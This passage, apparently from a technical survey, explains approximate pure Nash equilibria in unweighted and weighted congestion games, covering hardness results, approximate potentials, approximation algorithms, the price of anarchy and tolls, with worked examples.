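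Finding an approximate equilibrium is known to be hard only when the approximation is so fine that the equilibrium must be exact. If all costs are whole numbers below 2^k, a state with an approximation factor of 1 + 2^(−k) is an exact equilibrium, because any saving would be at least 1, which is a larger fraction of the cost than the factor allows. Finding such a state is PLS-complete even for linear latencies. For a factor of 1 + ε with ε fixed, such as 0.01, a polynomial-time algorithm may exist, or the problem may be PLS-complete.

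The factor of 1.61 still appears to be the best known in 2026. In 2022, Caragiannis and Jiang cited only the 2014 and 2020 papers as improvements on the original factors for congestion games.

### Is the stretch a limit of the method or of the problem?

Under standard complexity assumptions, modified latencies cannot reduce the stretch to 1, because finding a state with nearly the lowest potential is computationally hard.

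When a resource's latency equals its load, x users contribute 1 + 2 + … + x = x(x + 1)/2 to the potential. This would be their total latency if each user's latency were (x + 1)/2, so minimising the potential is the same as minimising total latency in a game with latencies (x + 1)/2. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021), by Paccagnan and Gairing, shows that if latencies have the form ax + b and a makes up at most a share s of a + b, it is NP-hard to guarantee a total latency within any factor smaller than 1 + s of the minimum. Here a and b are both ½, so s is ½ and it is NP-hard to guarantee a potential within any factor smaller than 1.5 of the minimum.

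Bilò and colleagues found that the corresponding limits for the potential with polynomial latencies are 1.5, 2.84, 6.75, 19.54 and 65.92 for degrees 1 to 5. An efficient algorithm achieves each of them.

Roughgarden's *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* gives a general argument that extends such limits from algorithms to equilibria. Suppose some efficiently computable f′ guaranteed that every equilibrium under f′ had a true potential below 1.5 times the lowest possible. Take games whose lowest potential is either at most C or at least 1.5C, where it is NP-hard to tell which. Any equilibrium under f′ would show which case holds, since its potential would be below 1.5C in the first case and at least 1.5C in the second. An equilibrium always exists and is easy to check, so it would serve as a short proof of either answer. Such proofs would then exist for all problems in NP and their complements,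 which complexity theorists do not expect.

For linear latencies, the best possible stretch therefore lies between 1.5 and 1.61, whatever modified latencies one chooses. For degree 5, the range is wider, from 65.92 to 98.14. The algorithm that achieves 1.5 for the whole game cannot simply replace the q-moves, because a low potential overall does not guarantee a low potential for every subset of players. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi write that they know of no other approximation algorithm that guarantees a low potential for every subset.

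These limits apply to the method, not to approximate equilibria. According to *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, minimising total cost remains hard when all resources have the same latency function. Getting the potential below 1.5 times its minimum is therefore hard even when every latency equals the load. But an exact equilibrium of such a game is easy to find. No latency exceeds n, so by the nmL bound from the first section, the players reach one after at most n²m improving moves. No player can gain by switching from that equilibrium, even though its potential may be well above the minimum.

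An algorithm that achieves an approximation factor below 1.5 for linear latencies would have to protect settled players without first guaranteeing that the next block's potential is close to its minimum. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi also expect further significant improvements may need new ideas.

In cut games, a block can be prepared in a different way. The usual method, in which players with less at stake make small improving moves, gives a factor of 3. Caragiannis and Jiang lowered it to 2.7371 by letting groups of these players switch sides simultaneously. They find the groups with a semidefinite program, an efficiently solvable optimisation problem that represents each player by a vector. If its optimal value is not positive, no group can raise its part of the potential by more than a factor of 2.7371. Otherwise, a randomised procedure turns the vectors into a group whose joint switch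 improves the potential considerably. This method still relies on bounding the stretch, so a version for linear congestion games could at best close the gap between 1.61 and 1.5.

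## What changes when some players load resources more than others?

So far every player has added the same load to a resource, but a lorry adds more load to a road than a car does, and a large data transfer adds more to a network link than a small one. In a weighted congestion game, each player u has a positive weight w_u, and the latency f_e(x) depends on the total weight x of a resource's users instead of their number. Such a game may have no potential, and may not even have a pure Nash equilibrium.

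A player's delay is the sum of the latencies of the resources in the player's strategy. Many papers define a player's cost as this delay multiplied by the player's weight. Both definitions give the same ρ-moves, because the weight multiplies the old and new delays equally, but the weighted cost makes it easier to build potentials.

### A lorry and a car on one road

Suppose a road has latency x², where x is the total weight on it, and a lorry has weight 10 and a car weight 1. If the car is alone on the road, its delay is 1, and the lorry's arrival raises it to 121. If the lorry is there first, its delay is 100, and the car's arrival raises it by 21%, to 121. In an unweighted game with this latency, one extra user can multiply a delay by at most 4.

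When players have different weights, the natural version of Rosenthal's potential still adds players to each resource one at a time, but multiplies the latency each player meets on arrival by that player's weight.

| Latency | Car arrives first | Lorry arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 × 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 | 10 × 10 + 1 × 11 = 111 |
| x² | 1 × 1 + 10 × 121 = 1,211 | 10 × 100 + 1 × 121 = 1,121 |

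The potential changes by the same amount as the mover's cost because we can treat the mover as the last player to have arrived. Removing that player lowers the potential by exactly that player's cost. This works only if the sum that defines the potential is the same for every order of arrival, as it is for the latency x but not for x².

For a linear latency ax + b and users with total weight L, the sum is always

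a × (L² + sum of the users' squared weights)/2 + bL.

Weighted games with linear latencies have a potential, so they always have an exact equilibrium. Caragiannis and colleagues credit the potential to Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis.

### A game without an equilibrium

With quadratic latencies, two players' best responses can cycle forever. In one example, a heavy player has weight 2 and a light player has weight 1. Of the four roads, the top left and bottom right have latency 9x, and the top right and bottom left have latency 2x². The heavy player uses either both top roads or both bottom roads, and the light player uses either both left roads or both right roads. They always share exactly one road.

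| Latency of the shared road | Heavy player's delay | Light player's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 9x | 27 + 8 = 35 | 27 + 2 = 29 |
| 2x² | 18 + 18 = 36 | 18 + 9 = 27 |

Whenever either player switches, the road they share changes from linear to quadratic or back. The heavy player prefers to share a linear road and the light player a quadratic one, so one of them always has an improving move. After four moves they are back where they started, so no function of the state can fall at every move, and this game cannot have a potential of any form.

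When the players share a quadratic road, however, only the heavy player wants to move, and its delay would fall by a factor of just 36/35, or about 1.03. Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik (2014), in a paper also titled *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, use the same layout and choose the weights and latencies that make it as unstable as possible. Every two-player game with quadratic latencies has an approximate equilibrium at a factor of about 1.054, and for any smaller factor some of these games have none. The corresponding factor for degree 4 is about 1.153. The paper lists 1.074 for degree 3, which is too low, because with weights 1 and 0.3 and latencies x and 0.4x³, one of the players can always cut their delay by a factor of more than 1.1.

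Harks and Klimm proved that linear and exponential latencies are the only ones that guarantee an exact equilibrium for all strategy sets. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that an equilibrium also always exists if each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, such as the spanning trees of a network (recounted in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond*, 2024).

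### Approximate potentials

A ρ-approximate potential is a function of the state that falls at every ρ-move but may rise when a player makes a smaller improvement. So, as with Rosenthal's potential, every sequence of ρ-moves must end at a ρ-approximate equilibrium, though possibly after very many moves.

For arbitrary non-decreasing latencies, the sum of all players' delays is an n-approximate potential, where n is the number of players. If a player's move changes their delay from c to c′, each of the other n − 1 players' delays rises by at most c′, because it can rise only on resources that the mover joins, whose delays total at most c′. The sum therefore changes by at most nc′ − c, so it falls if the mover cuts their own delay by more than a factor of n. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion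 Games* to prove that every weighted game has an n-approximate equilibrium.

Polynomial latencies allow a factor that does not depend on n. Caragiannis and Fanelli (2019), in *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies*, give a resource with latency x^k and total weight L the potential

L^(k+1)/(k + 1) + [k/(k + 1)] × (sum of w^(k+1) over its users).

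For k = 1 this is the exact potential from above. For k = 2, suppose a player of weight w joins a road where the other users together weigh r times as much. The player's weighted cost on the road is w³(1 + 2r + r²), and the potential rises by w³(1 + r + r²). The ratio of the cost to this rise is

1 + r/(1 + r + r²),

which is never below 1 and is highest at r = 1, where it equals 4/3.

Joining a road thus raises the potential by at most the player's cost on that road, and leaving a road lowers it by at least three quarters of the player's cost there. If a switch cuts a player's total cost by more than a factor of 4/3, the potential must fall. Roads the player keeps do not change the potential, but they add equally to the old and new costs, which makes such a large cut harder. Every weighted game with quadratic latencies therefore has a 4/3-approximate equilibrium.

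The same calculation for x^k gives a ratio of at most k, so games with latencies of degree d always have a d-approximate equilibrium. The actual maximum ratio is lower, about 1.785 for degree 3 and 2.326 for degree 4. The factor gets closer to 1 when each player's weight is small compared with the total weight of the other users on every resource. If the other users of each resource with latency x^k together always weigh at least 10·k times as much as any single user, the factor is at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

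Caragiannis and colleagues showed in 2011 that d!-approximate equilibria exist. Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik reduced the factor to d + 1 in 2014, and Caragiannis and Fanelli reduced it to d in 2019. The 2014 proof uses Rosenthal's sum with a fixed order of arrival. When the lightest users always arrive first, the sum is a (d + 1)-approximate potential. When the heaviest arrive first, it gives the same factors as the later potential for degrees 2 to 4. The method also yields a factor of 3/2 for all concave latencies, which rise ever more slowly as the load grows.

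Caragiannis and Fanelli tried several other potentials of the same type and conjecture that none can guarantee a factor below d. Even if they are right, equilibria with a smaller factor might exist, because a game can have an equilibrium without a potential that leads to it.

### Games without approximate equilibria

The bound of n guarantees that every two-player game has a 2-approximate equilibrium, so a game with no equilibrium at some larger factor needs more players. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues construct one by adding light players to the four-road game. Their game has two sets of roads, each with one main road and n side roads. The heavy player uses all the roads in one set. Light player i uses the main road of one set and side road i of the other, so it shares exactly one road with the heavy player. Side roads have latency proportional to x^d, and main roads have a flatter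 latency, x^k with a small k.

If the heavy player has a main road to itself, it is meeting every light player on a steep side road. By switching to the other set, it can meet all of them on the other main road instead. But a light player on a main road with the heavy one has a much higher delay there than on a main road with only light players, so it leaves for the other one. For suitable weights and large d, some player can always cut their delay by a factor of at least

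√d/(2 ln d).

For degrees 2, 3 and 4, one light player is the best choice, and the factors are about 1.054, 1.107 and 1.153.

If delays need not be polynomials, even the four-road layout can rule out equilibria within any factor smaller than the golden ratio, about 1.618. Suppose a main road delays each user by 1 when the heavy player is on it, and a side road delays each user by 0.618 when both players are on it. Otherwise, the roads cause no delay. When the players meet on a side road, the heavy player can reduce its delay from 1.618 to 1. When they meet on a main road, the light player can reduce its delay from 1 to 0.618. In both cases, the player divides its delay by the golden ratio.

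When there are n players and each has half the weight of the one before, the same idea shows that no approximation factor below the solution of (x + 1)^(n−1) = x^n can be guaranteed. This solution grows like n/ln n and is about 5.1 for ten players and about 29 for a hundred. The general guarantee gives factors of 10 and 100, so the two bounds are fairly close.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

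In a weighted game, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be hard. Dunkel and Schulz proved this for exact equilibria, and Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues proved it for approximate equilibria with polynomial latencies. The second proof combines a game that has no α-approximate equilibrium with a logic circuit made of players.

The circuit resembles Skopalik and Vöcking's, but each gate has only two resources, one for each output value. The resource for 1 has latency x^d, and the resource for 0 has latency 3^(d/2) × x^d, both multiplied by a factor that is much larger for gates nearer the inputs.

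If both inputs of a NAND gate are 1, the correct output, 0, costs the gate player only 3^(d/2), while 1 would cost 3^d because the player would be the third user. If at least one input is 0, the correct output, 1, costs at most 2^d, while 0 would cost at least 3^(d/2) × 2^d. The correct output is therefore cheaper by a factor of about 3^(d/2), after a small allowance for the later gates that take the player's output as an input. The players who represent the circuit's input bits also have no reason to change, so each possible input leads to exactly one equilibrium of the circuit.

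The output player connects the circuit to the other game. If the output is 1, this player also uses every resource of that game, which raises their costs so much that the game's own players move to a spare resource with a fixed cost and stay there. If the output is 0, their own resources have a low cost compared with the spare one, so they return to them and never settle. The combined game has an α-approximate equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1. Deciding whether such an input exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

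The construction works for any α and any degree d ≥ 2 for which a game without an α-approximate equilibrium exists. Finding such a game for a larger α would therefore extend the NP-completeness result to that α. For arbitrary latencies, a similar construction works for α up to order n/ln n.

The circuit uses no weights, so it also yields a result about ordinary congestion games. Even with linear latencies, for every ρ below √3 (about 1.73), it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a ρ-approximate equilibrium in which a given player uses a given strategy. An efficient algorithm can find a 1.7-approximate equilibrium, as the previous section explained, but unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always decide whether there is one in which that player uses that strategy.

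### Replacing the game by one with a potential

To compute an approximate equilibrium when the game has no potential, Caragiannis and colleagues change the latencies so that the order of arrival stops mattering. On a road with latency x², two users with weights a and b experience a latency of a² + 2ab + b². The change gives all three products the same coefficient, 2, and the latency becomes 2a² + 2ab + 2b². For the lorry and the car, it is 222 instead of 121. Alone on the road, the lorry now has a latency of 200 and the car 2. The sum over arrivals is

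1 × 2 + 10 × 222 = 2,222

if the car comes first, and

10 × 200 + 1 × 222 = 2,222

if the lorry does.

For a latency x^k, the modified latency gives every product of player weights the coefficient k!. It is at least as high as the true latency and, for polynomials of degree d, at most d! times as high. If no player can cut their modified cost by more than a factor of ρ, no player can cut their true cost by more than a factor of d! × ρ. Caragiannis and colleagues call the modified games Ψ-games. These games have exact equilibria, and the 2011 paper used this to prove that d!-approximate equilibria exist in the original games.

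In the four-road game, sharing a linear road gives the heavy and light players modified delays of 43 and 31, and sharing a quadratic road gives them 46 and 37. Both now prefer a linear road, so the modified game has an equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the light player could still reduce its true delay from 29 to 27, a factor of 1.07, which is well below the guaranteed limit of 2.

The algorithm then runs on the modified game in phases, much like the unweighted block algorithm, but it cannot assign players to blocks in advance. In an unweighted game, a player's cost after a best response is at most n^d times their optimistic cost. Weighted games have no such limit, because a car may have to share its only road with a lorry a million times its weight. The weighted algorithm therefore uses each player's current cost to decide which moves they may make and when they stop for good, so a player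 may move in many phases before stopping.

Play can start from any state, but the number of phases now grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest initial cost and the lowest possible cost. The bound on the number of moves therefore now depends on the size of the latencies, and is polynomial in the number of digits in the game's description.

Weights also make it harder to protect settled players, those who have stopped moving. In an unweighted game, a mover can raise a settled player's cost by no more than the mover's own new cost. Suppose instead that a player of weight 100 has settled on a road with latency x², and a car of weight 1 joins. The car's weighted cost is 10,201, but the settled player's rises by 20,100, from 1,000,000 to 1,020,100. This increase is larger than the car's cost but only 2% of the settled player's own. The proof therefore allows a settled player's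 cost to rise in each phase by a small percentage plus a multiple of the movers' potential. It makes the percentages small enough that their combined effect over all phases is negligible.

For linear latencies, the modified game is the same as the original, and the guarantee is (3 + √5)/2 + O(γ), or about 2.62. Here γ > 0 can be arbitrarily small, and the number of moves is polynomial in 1/γ. The guarantee is larger than the unweighted factor of 2 because the bound on the stretch is higher when loads need not be whole numbers.

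For degree d ≥ 2, the paper bounds the stretch of the modified game by slightly more than 2^d × (d + 1)^(d+1). Returning to the original game multiplies this bound by d!, so the final factor is d^(2d+o(d)). For quadratic latencies, it is just over 108 × 2 = 216.

### Best responses in the actual game

A move that lowers a player's delay in the modified game can raise it in the original. When the two players in the four-road game share a quadratic road, the light player can switch to sharing a linear one, which lowers its modified delay from 37 to 31 but raises its true delay from 27 to 29. Caragiannis and colleagues also describe a version of their algorithm that uses only true best responses, but its approximation factor is much worse, at d^(O(d²)).

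Giannakopoulos, Noarov and Schulz, in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses*, obtain a factor of d^(d+o(d)) with true best responses. They leave the latencies alone and use an approximate potential that depends only on the total weight L on each resource. For a latency x^k, it is

L^(k+1) + [(k + 1)/2] × L^k,

after scaling the weights so that none is below 1. When a player joins a resource, this potential rises by at least the player's weighted cost there and at most d + 1 times that cost. On the quadratic road, it rises by 1,510 when the lorry joins the car, about 1.25 times the lorry's cost of 1,210. When the car joins the lorry, it rises by 362.5, almost three times the car's cost of 121.

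Because of this spread, an improvement by less than a factor of d + 1 might raise the potential. The small moves that prepare players for their last phase must therefore meet an improvement threshold just above d + 1, whereas the earlier algorithms could use one just above 1. The prepared players are also further from equilibrium, so their potential may be further above its minimum.

To bound the second effect, Giannakopoulos, Noarov and Schulz use the price of anarchy. They prove that for ρ-approximate equilibria of weighted games it is exactly z^(d+1), where z is the positive solution of ρ(z + 1)^d = z^(d+1). The potential of any group of players is between one and d + 1 times their total cost, so it exceeds its minimum by at most d + 1 times the price of anarchy. The threshold for large moves only has to be somewhat higher than this, and they choose

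p = (2d + 3)(d + 1)(4d)^(d+1).

The final guarantee is slightly above p. It contains no factor of d!, because there is no modified game to translate back from.

Under the bounds in the two papers, the newer algorithm has the smaller factor only from degree 9 onwards. For quadratic latencies, its factor p is 10,752, compared with 216 for the earlier algorithm. At low degrees, its advantages are that players make only moves that benefit them and that it requires no information about a player's strategies beyond the best response.

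The algorithm of Feldotto and colleagues in *Computing approximate pure nash equilibria in shapley value weighted congestion games* also achieves d^(d+o(d)) for weighted games, but only with high probability, because it estimates players' costs by random sampling. According to Giannakopoulos, Noarov and Schulz, its running time grows with the number of strategies, which is a problem in road networks with exponentially many routes.

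### When the weights and coefficients are similar

*ρ/(1-ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2022) limits how much the weights and coefficients can differ, and uses no phases. All weights lie between 1 and W, and no positive coefficient in the latencies is more than A times another. These limits make every player's cost a reasonable share of the potential, so each sufficiently large improvement lowers the potential noticeably.

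Their first algorithm plays best responses in a Ψ-game and reaches a factor of d!/(1 − ε). For linear latencies d! is 1, so it gets as close to an exact equilibrium as one likes. The second plays in the actual game and reaches

2W(d + 1)/[(2W + d + 1)(1 − ε)].

For quadratic latencies and small ε, this value is about 1.71 if W = 2 and 2.61 if W = 10. It is always at most (d + 1)/(1 − ε).

With n players, m resources and a highest possible cost of C, the second algorithm needs at most on the order of

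(n/ε) × m × A × (d + 1) × n^d × W^(d+1) × ln(nC)

moves. Doubling the largest weight in a quadratic game multiplies this by 8. A appears in full, not as a logarithm, so a game whose coefficients differ by a factor of a trillion has a bound a trillion times higher than one with equal coefficients. The phase-based algorithms need only polynomially many moves in such games, but their factors are far worse.

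If all players have the same strategy set, Ren and colleagues can use Chien and Sinclair's argument that any player could copy the mover. A, m and n^d then drop out of the bound, which becomes (n/ε) × (1 + W)^(d+1) × ln(nC), again up to a constant. The weights remain in the bound because a heavy player who copies a light one may incur a much higher cost.

### The gaps

The table compares the factors for games without limits on the weights or coefficients. The algorithms can approach the factors in the last column but not reach them.

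| Latencies | An equilibrium always exists at | Some games have none below | A polynomial-time algorithm achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | – | 2.62 |
| Degree 2 | 1.334 | 1.054 | 216 |
| Degree 3 | 1.785 | 1.107 | 12,288 |
| Degree 4 | 2.326 | 1.153 | 1,200,000 |
| Large degree d | d | √d/(2 ln d) | d^(d+o(d)) |
| Arbitrary, n players | n | about n/ln n | PLS-hard for every computable factor |

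Whether every game with quadratic latencies has a 1.2-approximate equilibrium is an open question. For polynomial latencies of large degree d, the same question is open for approximation factors between roughly √d and d. For each factor in this range, either every game has an approximate equilibrium, or deciding whether a given game has one is NP-complete.

The gap between the approximation factor known to exist and the one that can be computed quickly is much larger. In a game with cubic latencies, if players move only when doing so cuts their cost by more than a factor of 1.785, they eventually reach an equilibrium with that factor, but this may take exponentially many moves. The fast algorithm guarantees only a factor of 12,288. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the analysis by Giannakopoulos, Noarov and Schulz needs a threshold p above the price of anarchy, which grows roughly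 like (d/ln d)^(d+1) even for exact equilibria. An algorithm with a factor close to d would need another way to protect settled players.

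## How good for the group are the states that these moves reach?

The algorithms of the earlier sections aim for stable states, which no player wants to leave. Such a state can still have a high total cost to the players, and some players may have a strong reason to leave a state whose total cost is low. Researchers measure how good a state is for the group by dividing its total cost by the lowest total cost of any state.

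### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced, is the largest value of this ratio at any equilibrium. For exact equilibria with linear latencies, it is 2.5. The three-player game with a stretch of 2 also reaches this limit. Its total cost is 15 when all three players use their long strategies and 6 when they all use their short ones, and both states are exact equilibria.

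The proof that no linear game does worse is short. Suppose each resource's latency equals its load, and let x be the load at an equilibrium and y the load in the cheapest state. Write C and C* for the total costs of the two states. No player gains by switching alone to their strategy in the cheapest state, so

C = sum of x² ≤ sum of y(x + 1).

For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is at most x²/3 + 5y²/3. The right-hand side is therefore at most C/3 + 5C*/3, so C ≤ 2.5 × C*.

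At a ρ-approximate equilibrium, the right-hand side has an extra factor of ρ, and the limit rises quickly with ρ. Christodoulou and colleagues found its exact value for every ρ. It is 22/3, or about 7.33, for ρ = 2, and about 5.2 for ρ = 1.61, the factor that the best known algorithm approaches.

A four-player game reaches 22/3. Each player has a resource of type A, whose latency equals its load, and one of type B, whose latency is half its load. The short strategy consists of the player's own two resources. The long strategy consists of the other three players' A resources and two of their B resources, arranged so that each B resource appears in two long strategies. If everyone uses the long strategy, each player's total latency is 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. A player who switched alone would have a latency of 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, half as much, so this is a 2-approximate equilibrium. If everyone uses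 the short strategy, each player's latency is 1.5, which gives the ratio 11/1.5 = 22/3.

Steeper latencies make both limits worse. With quadratic latencies, the general formula of Christodoulou and colleagues gives 9.58 for exact equilibria and about 36.7 for 2-approximate ones.

A larger tolerance also admits better states. With linear latencies, the state with the lowest total latency over all players is a 2-approximate equilibrium. If one player deviates from it, the total falls by at least the player's old latency on each resource they leave and rises by at most twice their new latency on each resource they join. Since the total was already at its minimum, the player's old latency is at most twice the new one. For polynomial latencies of degree d the factor is d + 1, and Christodoulou and colleagues show that no smaller factor works in every game.

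The 2-approximate equilibria (ρ = 2) therefore include both the lowest-cost state and states with seven times its cost, so an algorithm that finds one of these equilibria is not guaranteed to find a low-cost one.

### Low total cost can come first

Players can reach a fairly low total cost long before they reach an equilibrium. Awerbuch and colleagues proved this for players with different strategy sets. Like Chien and Sinclair's theorem for symmetric games, their result assumes that players make only ε-moves and that everyone gets a turn within any T consecutive steps.

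Take a number δ below 1/8 and at least 4ε. With polynomial latencies and bounded jump α, play reaches a state whose total cost is at most 1 + O(δ) times the price of anarchy times the minimum. From any starting state, this takes at most on the order of

(αn/(εδ)) × ln(Φ_start/Φ_min) × T

steps, where Φ_start is the potential at the start and Φ_min the lowest possible. The paper's title promises "nearly optimal" solutions, but for linear latencies this means close to 2.5 times the lowest total cost.

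The proof adds up what each player could save by a best response. Call this sum Δ. If players are not at an equilibrium, each one's cost exceeds the cost of switching to their strategy in the cheapest state by at most their own possible saving. Adding Δ to the earlier inequality gives, for linear latencies,

C ≤ 2.5 × C* + 1.5 × Δ.

When Δ is a small share of C, the total cost is therefore already close to the limit for exact equilibria.

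When Δ is larger, some player j can save at least δC/n, which is at least δΦ/n. Others may move before j does. If their total cost is small compared with j's possible saving, their moves cannot change j's options much, and j can still save at least half as much when its turn comes. If their total cost is larger, their own savings have already lowered Φ substantially. In both cases, Φ falls by at least a fraction εδ/(4αn) within T steps.

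The players reach such a state in polynomial time, but not quickly. With 100 players, α = 2, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.02, the argument guarantees a total cost of at most 2.66 times the minimum. If Φ starts at 100 times its lowest value, reaching that guarantee may take about 37 million rounds of T steps.

The minimum saving also matters for total cost. Awerbuch and colleagues constructed a linear game in which players make exact best responses and everyone gets regular turns, yet the total cost is still of order √n/log n times the minimum after exponentially many moves. A group of about √n players keeps moving for small savings, and whenever certain other players get a turn, the group is on the resource that would otherwise have been their low-cost alternative.

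### Giving everyone a similar number of turns

Exact best responses do reach good states quickly if no player moves much more often than the rest. In *The speed of Convergence in Congestion Games under Best Response Dynamics* (2012), Fanelli, Flammini and Moscardelli considered games with linear latencies in which each player makes at least one best response, and at most a constant number, in every O(n) steps. On the order of n log log n best responses then bring the total cost within a constant factor of the minimum. Some games need this many, even if every strategy is a single resource.

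Fanelli and colleagues studied how unequal turns affect the total cost. If each player moves at least once and at most β times in every T best responses, the total cost is O(β) times the minimum after T × ⌈log log n⌉ best responses. This dependence on β is almost unavoidable, because for any small constant η > 0, some games keep the ratio of total cost to the minimum at order β^(1−η) or higher for exponentially many moves. In symmetric games, however, unequal turns do not raise the ratio in this way.

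The double logarithm appears because each round reduces the ratio C/C* to roughly its square root. At the start of a round, the latencies on the strategies that players use in the optimal state add up to the sum of xy, not counting the load each player would add by switching. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(C × C*), which equals C* × √(C/C*). A player who makes a best response gets a latency no higher than their strategy in the optimal state would give them. Moves during the round can raise the latencies on those strategies, so the bound also depends on β.

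If we ignore constants, a ratio of a million drops to 1,000 after one round, about 32 after two and about 6 after three. But the constants matter. With one move per player in each round, the proof only guarantees that the ratio falls to about 33, which is much weaker than the 2.5 that Awerbuch and colleagues approach with far more moves.

### Why these states need not last

A low total cost limits how much the players can save together, but one player may still be able to cut their own cost by a large factor. Suppose 1,000 players each have a fixed cost of 100, and one more player has a cost of 10 but could reduce it to 1. The total cost is within 0.01% of its minimum, yet this player could cut their cost by a factor of ten. The algorithm by Caragiannis and colleagues therefore has to settle players with small costs too, although they hardly affect the total.

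Players may also leave a low-cost state, since an improving move can raise the total cost, as P1's did in the four-player game of the first section. With linear latencies, improving moves can at most double the total, so a state at 2.5 times the minimum cannot lead to one above 5 times the minimum. Awerbuch and colleagues also bound how many states with a total cost above their guarantee the players can visit, however long play continues.

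### Infinitely many small players

In games with finitely many players, two exact equilibria can have very different total costs, like the 15 and 6 above. With infinitely many drivers, each too small to affect any latency alone, all exact equilibria have the same total cost, so we can ask how much a small tolerance changes that cost.

Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, answer this for polynomial latencies of degree d. If every driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest available, the ratio of the total cost to that of an exact equilibrium lies between

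1 − √(dε) + O(ε) and 1 + √(dε) + O(ε),

where the constants in O(ε) depend only on d. They also give exact limits for every ε, with games that match them.

Their example has ten stages in a row, each with two parallel roads. One road's delay equals the share of traffic that uses it, and the other's is always 1. At the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the variable road at every stage, for a total delay of 10. If each driver instead takes the fixed road at exactly one stage, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each stage, the variable roads have a delay of 0.9 and every driver's total delay is 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1. The fastest route, which uses only variable roads, then takes 9. Everyone saves 9% compared with the equilibrium by accepting a route about 1.1% slower than the fastest.

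The square root appears because the minimum extra cost of the detours grows with the square of the reduction in latency. To lower latencies by a fraction t, drivers must move at least about a fraction t/d of the traffic off the affected roads. At the new latencies, the detours then add at least about t²/d of the total cost. The tolerance allows them to add at most about ε, so t can be at most about √(dε).

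The layout of the network can make the change much smaller. Cheng and Jiang consider series-parallel networks, which have one origin and one destination and are built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. If no route has more than h roads, the possible reduction is about hε for small ε, and the increase is at most ε. Other networks allow changes of order √ε even when no route has more than three roads.

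A navigation service could use this tolerance to reduce travel times, but the theorem does not imply that drivers would find the better routes by themselves. In general networks, the same tolerance also allows travel times to rise by a similar amount.

### How firmly players hold the worst equilibria

Hill and colleagues return to games with finitely many players and ask whether players can strongly prefer to keep an equilibrium with a high total cost. They measure this preference by the stability margin from the second section, written here as S, which is what players would lose by switching alone to their part of the lowest-cost state, as a share of the total cost.

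For linear latencies, the proof of the 2.5 bound already shows that it cannot. The players' costs after these separate switches add up to (1 + S)C, so (1 + S)C ≤ C/3 + 5C*/3, and hence

C ≤ [5/(2 + 3S)] × C*.

An equilibrium whose total cost is twice the lowest possible has a margin of at most 1/6. If the margin is 1/2, the total cost is at most 1.43 times the lowest possible.

Hill and colleagues replace this type of bound, which they credit to earlier work, with a linear program that also covers tolls. The program accounts for every way players can use a resource at the equilibrium, in the optimal state, or in both, and its size grows exponentially with the number of players. For polynomial latencies of degree up to 5, it gives strictly better bounds at some margins.

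Because the margin is zero at the worst possible ratio, Hill and colleagues conclude that such equilibria are probably rare and that players could escape them by randomising among strategies of equal cost. Their theorem concerns exact equilibria and does not measure how rare these equilibria are. With a tolerance, players can remain in a high-cost state, as in the four-player game above, where each could halve their cost but none has a 2-move.

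### Tolls that lower the worst case

A planner can also change which states are equilibria, for example with a toll that charges each user for the delay they add to the others. When a player switches, their total charge (delay plus toll) then changes by exactly the change in total cost, so the state with the lowest total cost becomes an equilibrium, but other equilibria may remain. In the three-player game, this toll raises the charge for a resource with x users from x to 2x − 1. When everyone uses the long strategies, each player's charge is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 and would be 5 + 3 = 8 after switching alone, so this state, with total cost 15, remains an equilibrium.

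*Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* instead chooses tolls to minimise the worst ratio. It uses a linear program like the one for modified latencies, but with total cost in place of the potential. The tolls are refundable, so they do not count towards the total cost. For linear latencies they reduce the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2.012, which rules out the equilibrium with total cost 15.

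| Degree | No tolls | Tolls based on each resource alone | Tolls based on the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.583 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 15.56 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.6 | 65.12 | 52 |
| 5 | 1,414 | 641.32 | 203 |

The last column comes from an algorithm by Bilò and Vinci that requires the entire game as input. Tolls based on each resource alone require only that resource's latency function and a bound on the number of players, so they remain valid when resources or players are added or removed. Their guarantee is only slightly weaker for linear latencies, but about three times weaker at degree 5.
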